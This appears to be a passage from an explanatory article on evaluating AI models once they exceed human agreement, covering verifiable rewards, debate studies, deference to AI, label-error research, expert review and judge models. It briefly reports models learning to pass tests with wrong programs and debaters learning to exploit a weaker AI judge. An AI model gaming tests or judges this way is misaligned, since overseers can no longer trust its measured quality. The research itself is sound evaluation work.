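Training with the same tests gives mostly correct programs on a problem the model could already half solve, and mostly wrong ones on a problem it could hardly solve. Correctness improves in every row, but the model also gets better at passing the tests with wrong programs. The earlier experiment that rewarded programs for passing their two easiest tests fits this pattern.

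The checker's errors are systematic. A wrong program that passes its tests once will pass them every time, so rerunning them doesn't help, but adding tests on new kinds of input can. A good checker therefore removes the effects of annotators' slips, tastes and weakness for a confident style, but it still misses any mistake that the test writer didn't anticipate.

He et al. see some promise in rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In an early test, a reward of this kind kept improving the model without the collapse they had seen with rewards based on the model's own confidence. But many things people want from an assistant, such as tactful advice or a clear explanation, have no such check.

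### Helping people judge

For those tasks, developers can try to improve the human judgment. One way is to have a model critique an answer, which gives the annotator specific flaws to look for. In the Paris example, a critique might flag the date 987 as wrong, and an annotator who would never have checked it can look it up. Critiques don't help with flaws that the critic also misses, and a persuasive false criticism can make judgment worse.

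Another way to get signal is decomposition, which splits a hard judgment into easier ones. An annotator who can't evaluate a long proof may be able to check each of its steps. The steps have to be much easier to check than the whole, because mistakes accumulate. If a proof has ten steps and the annotator judges each correctly 97% of the time, all ten judgments are right only 74% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 90%.

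A rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, reduces disagreement that comes from vague instructions. But if the rubric gives a point for every added fact, every annotator will overrate padded answers, so agreement will rise even though the labels now share a new error.

Researchers have tested debate more directly with human judges. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false argument is easier to spot when an opponent has a reason to expose it. They usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

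*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. In both experiments, people answered before and after getting help.

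| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Debate, with a weighted vote of several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

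The COVID-19 result is the stronger evidence. The two groups started at nearly the same accuracy and ended ten points apart, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The improvement in the 2026 experiment is larger but harder to interpret, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the single-adviser group. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and for a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin flip. Accuracy on related questions also rose after a debate, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that change.

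Debate did not reliably help AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Debate can remove mistakes that a person recognizes after hearing the other side, but not those that still look right after both sides have spoken. Training debaters to win would reward them for finding more mistakes of the second kind.

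### When help leads to deference

A single adviser who is often wrong is an easy baseline to beat. In practice, people usually see an answer from a model they know is right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would score about 75%, so useful help has to beat both that figure and unaided judgment.

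Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before chatting with GPT-4. This made them more accurate on questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with its guidance on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who chatted for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. As models learn more, people will have fewer answers to contribute.

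Deference also changes the kinds of errors in labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected AI-generated labels. Those who viewed AI less favorably were more accurate because they left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected.

Suppose an AI suggests labels for a yes-or-no task and is right 75% of the time. Annotators accept all of its correct labels and, independently of one another, 80% of its wrong ones. Each annotator is then right 80% of the time, and two annotators agree 92% of the time. But a majority vote of five is right only 76% of the time, because when the AI is wrong, most annotators usually repeat its mistake. These annotators agree more often than most annotators in the preference datasets described earlier, but much of that agreement comes from the AI.

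## How can anyone tell whether a model past agreement is better?

Telling whether the model is better requires information from outside the annotators' labels, such as expert review or later outcomes. A worse model can match the labels more closely than a better one, as with reward models near the agreement ceiling.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and uses majority votes as its labels. The majority is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20.

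| Model | Right where the majority is right | Right where the majority is wrong | Match with the majority | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 95% | 85% |
| B | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85% | 95% |
| C | 65 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 85% | 65% |

B and C match the majority equally often, though B is far more accurate. A matches the majority more often than B but makes three times as many mistakes.

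The reversal of A and B is an example of a general result from *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The paper proves that when a language model labels a test with two possible answers per question, and several other models are right everywhere the labeling model is right, scoring them against its labels exactly reverses their true order. The proof also works if the labels come from a majority vote. Real models don't fit the condition perfectly, but their ranking can still be very different from the true one, as it was when Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, supplied the labels for ten leading models.

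### A certificate without true labels

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu and colleagues propose a way to show that a model beats the average annotator when nobody knows the true labels. The average annotator means one annotator picked at random, not the majority vote. The method calculates the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. The model is more accurate if its lowest possible accuracy is above the annotator's highest.

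The limit on annotators comes from their agreement. Two annotators agree at least whenever both are right. Suppose that when one annotator is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual, which is normal because some items are easy for everyone. Both are then right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement).

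With agreement of 0.73, the average annotator is right at most about 85% of the time. The strict version of the proof also pairs each annotator with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement and raises the limit for small panels, to 91% with three annotators. Xu and colleagues mostly use the version without these pairs. The two limits converge as the panel grows, but the lower one isn't strictly guaranteed for a small panel whose members differ in accuracy.

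The limit on the model is its match with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. Where the majority is right, matching it means being right. Where the majority is wrong, Xu and colleagues assume that the model gives the true label at least as often as any single wrong one. Its correct answers on those items then make up for the mistakes it shares with the majority, so

model's accuracy ≥ match with the majority.

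They applied the method to published results on two datasets. One contains sentences from film reviews, labeled by sentiment, and the other contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether one follows from the other.

| Task | Annotators per item | Limit on average annotator (strict version) | Best listed model's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels | 3 | 0.939 (0.960) | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five labels | 3 | 0.660 (0.790) | 0.591 |
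| Inference, three labels | 5 | 0.879 (0.904) | 0.919 |

The best models pass even the strict limit on two of the three tasks. Xu and colleagues also calculate how confident we can be that the lead isn't due to a lucky sample of test items. With N items, the confidence is at least

1 − e^(−2N × t²) − e^(−2N × u²),

where t and u are allowances for chance in the two limits, chosen so that the limits just meet. Using the less strict limit, this gives 99.99% for inference, which has 10,000 test items, but only 62% for two-label sentiment, which has 1,821.

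### When the certificate is wrong

These confidence levels account only for sampling error, not for the chance that one of the assumptions is false. The assumption about the model is doubtful for any model trained on human labels.

With two labels, the assumption requires the model to be right on at least half of the items where most annotators are wrong. Xu and colleagues call it mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but a model that has learned annotators' shared errors can do worse than guessing on those items. Model A in the first table is right on only a quarter of them, so its match of 95% overstates its accuracy by ten points.

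The method can even certify a model that is worse than the average annotator. In the earlier dataset, annotators are right 84% of the time and agree about 94% of the time, but most of them are wrong on a fifth of the items. The method puts their accuracy at 97% or less. If a model learned to match the majority of a large pool on every item, the method would put its accuracy at 100%, though it is actually 80%. Adding annotators and test items would only increase the statistical confidence in this wrong conclusion.

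To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues generated images containing 20 to 40 colored shapes and asked ten crowdworkers for the most common color or the most common shape. Both assumptions held. When most workers named the wrong shape, a weaker model was right 58% of the time and a stronger one 89% of the time. When most named the wrong color, both models were right every time.

This is a favorable test, though, because the models had no chance to learn the workers' mistakes. The workers labeled 100 images for each task, while the models trained on separate sets of 128 or 512 generated images and found their answers by detecting and counting objects. Language models trained on human sentiment labels, by contrast, can learn the labelers' mistakes.

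The assumption about annotators can also fail, for example if one knows only law and another only medicine, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to test both assumptions where possible. This is good advice because agreement alone can't reveal an error that everyone shares, so the method can't fully replace true labels.

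### Blind expert review

A small number of expert labels can often settle the comparison if experts spend them on the right items. Where the model and the majority agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those items can't show which is more accurate. With two labels, the model is more accurate than the majority exactly when it is right on more than half of the items where they differ. With any number of labels,

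model's accuracy − majority's accuracy = D × (M − H),

where D is the share of items on which they differ, and M and H are the shares of those disputed items that the model and the human majority get right.

Suppose the model and the majority differ on 12% of a test set, and experts review 150 of the disputed items. They side with the model on 90 and with the majority on 60. The model's estimated lead is 0.12 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. A random sample would need about 1,250 items to include 150 disputed ones.

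Disputed items alone can't show how accurate the model or the majority is, because they leave out the errors the two share. Experts therefore also need to judge a random sample of the agreed items. If they reject 10% of the agreed labels in this example, the model's accuracy is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.6, or about 86%, and the majority's is about 84%.

The experts shouldn't know which label came from the model, since their trust or distrust of AI may bias their choice. They also need time and reference material, or they may repeat the annotators' mistakes. Even careful experts may apply a different standard from the annotators, as the two panels of summary raters did, so the developer has to decide whose standard the test should measure.

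### Corrected test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used Cleanlab to flag suspect test labels in ten widely used datasets. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item and chose the original label, a classifier's predicted label, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

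On average, about half the flagged labels were errors, and at least 3.3% of all test labels were wrong. The share of wrong test labels ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. In ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

Removing these errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. But on the 1,428 images for which most workers agreed on a different label, the ranking nearly reversed when the new labels replaced the originals. NASNet, a large classifier, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

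| Classifier | Gave the original, wrong label | Gave the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |

None of these images were in the training data, so NASNet hadn't memorized their labels. It must have learned patterns in how people mislabel photographs and applied them to these images. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models fit such patterns more closely, or that researchers chose newer models' designs partly for their scores on faulty labels, but their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

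The reversal may also be partly due to how the images were chosen. A corrected label had to be one that a ResNet-50 classifier had proposed, which favors similar models, and a version of ResNet-50 came second. A similar reversal on CIFAR-10 is based on only 18 images.

These images make up about 3% of the usable ImageNet test set, so a 16-point difference on them changes overall accuracy by only half a point. NASNet is still the better classifier on ordinary photographs. The errors matter more when they are common or when models have similar accuracy. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of such images rose from 3% to 9%.

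Checking only flagged labels misses many errors. Three of the researchers and an experienced labeler examined 934 flagged ImageNet images and 1,000 unflagged ones without knowing which were which. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. This suggests that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels have some problem, rather than 6%. But in more than half of the faulty unflagged images, the original label was correct and a second label also fit. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images came with an alternative label that was clearly better than the original.

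Reviewers can also adopt the model's mistakes. One photograph of a camel spider was originally labeled "tick", and the classifier proposed "scorpion". Both labels were wrong, but the crowdworkers chose "scorpion". The experts spent 67 seconds on an image, compared with the workers' 5, and rejected both candidate labels more often. Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the candidates would reduce this problem.

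### Later outcomes

For some tasks, later events show who was right. If an AI system marks a tumor that two radiologists both missed, a test based on the radiologists' labels counts the mark as a false alarm, but a biopsy or a cancer diagnosis a year later shows that the system was correct.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used such outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

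| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the result met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

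Even outcomes need interpretation. The reported rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the improvement in the second row therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing later. Some of the additional cancers might have become dangerous after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

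Outcomes can also take years to arrive. The trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026, by which time a language model would be obsolete. Developers can shorten the wait by testing a new model on old cases whose outcomes are already known, provided those outcomes weren't in its training data.

### Can a judge model replace the experts?

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model judge outputs instead. If the judge is biased, a small set of true labels can correct its average score:

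estimate = judge's average score on all outputs + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labeled outputs.

Suppose a judge passes 88% of 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that experts also checked, the judge passed 89% and the experts passed 84%, a difference of 5 points. The corrected estimate is 88 − 5, or 83%. Scoring more answers with the judge makes the 88% more precise, but the precision of the 5-point correction depends on the 200 expert labels.

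Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge's scores can reduce the need for true labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, n true labels combined with unlimited judge scores are equivalent to at most n / (1 − ρ²) true labels alone. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right, so such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

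The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and the judge makes at least as many. Suppose the model and the judge are each right on 90% of items. In the best case, the judge catches all of the model's mistakes but also rejects an equal number of correct answers. Half of its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 true labels combined with the judge's scores give about as precise an estimate as 1,800 true labels alone.

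High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. A judge that passes 90% of this model's answers at random gives no reduction, even though it agrees with the true scores 82% of the time and has no average bias.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Each output gets a true score of right or wrong, and the labeled outputs are a random sample.
- The estimate has no bias on average.
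- The method doesn't use the content of the items to predict where the judge errs.
- Judging an output is about as hard as producing it.

A judge can reduce the need for true labels more when judging is easier than doing the task. Under a more general version of the theorem, which also covers judges that give probabilities, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of true labels needed by up to a factor of four.

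In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass-or-fail scores, the gain was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the gain somewhat, but it was still less than a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Accepting a little bias can reduce the total error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms, and restrict both rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. Doing this separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains came mostly when human labels were scarce. The method treats the human labels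 as true, so it can't correct errors in them.

Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowdworkers. Once a model is more accurate than a crowd's majority vote, even a huge number of crowd labels can at most double the value of the true labels.

### A procedure for practitioners

1. Decide what "better" means and whether the task has true labels. If it is a matter of taste, the most a test can show is that the model predicts the preferences of a particular group.
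2. Collect the items on which the model and the majority label differ. Draw about 150 of them at random, and about 150 of the items on which they agree.
3. Mix the two samples and have at least two experts answer each item, with time to look things up. Show them the candidate labels only afterward, in random order and without their sources, and let them choose "both" or "neither".
4. Calculate the model's lead from the disputed items, with its margin of error. Use the agreed items to estimate how often the model and the majority are wrong together.
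5. Look for a pattern in those shared mistakes, such as long answers or popular misconceptions, and have experts label more items of that kind.
6. Use a judge model to extend the test only after measuring its errors against the expert labels, and measure them again for each new model.
7. If later outcomes will show who was right, record the model's answers now and score them when the outcomes arrive.
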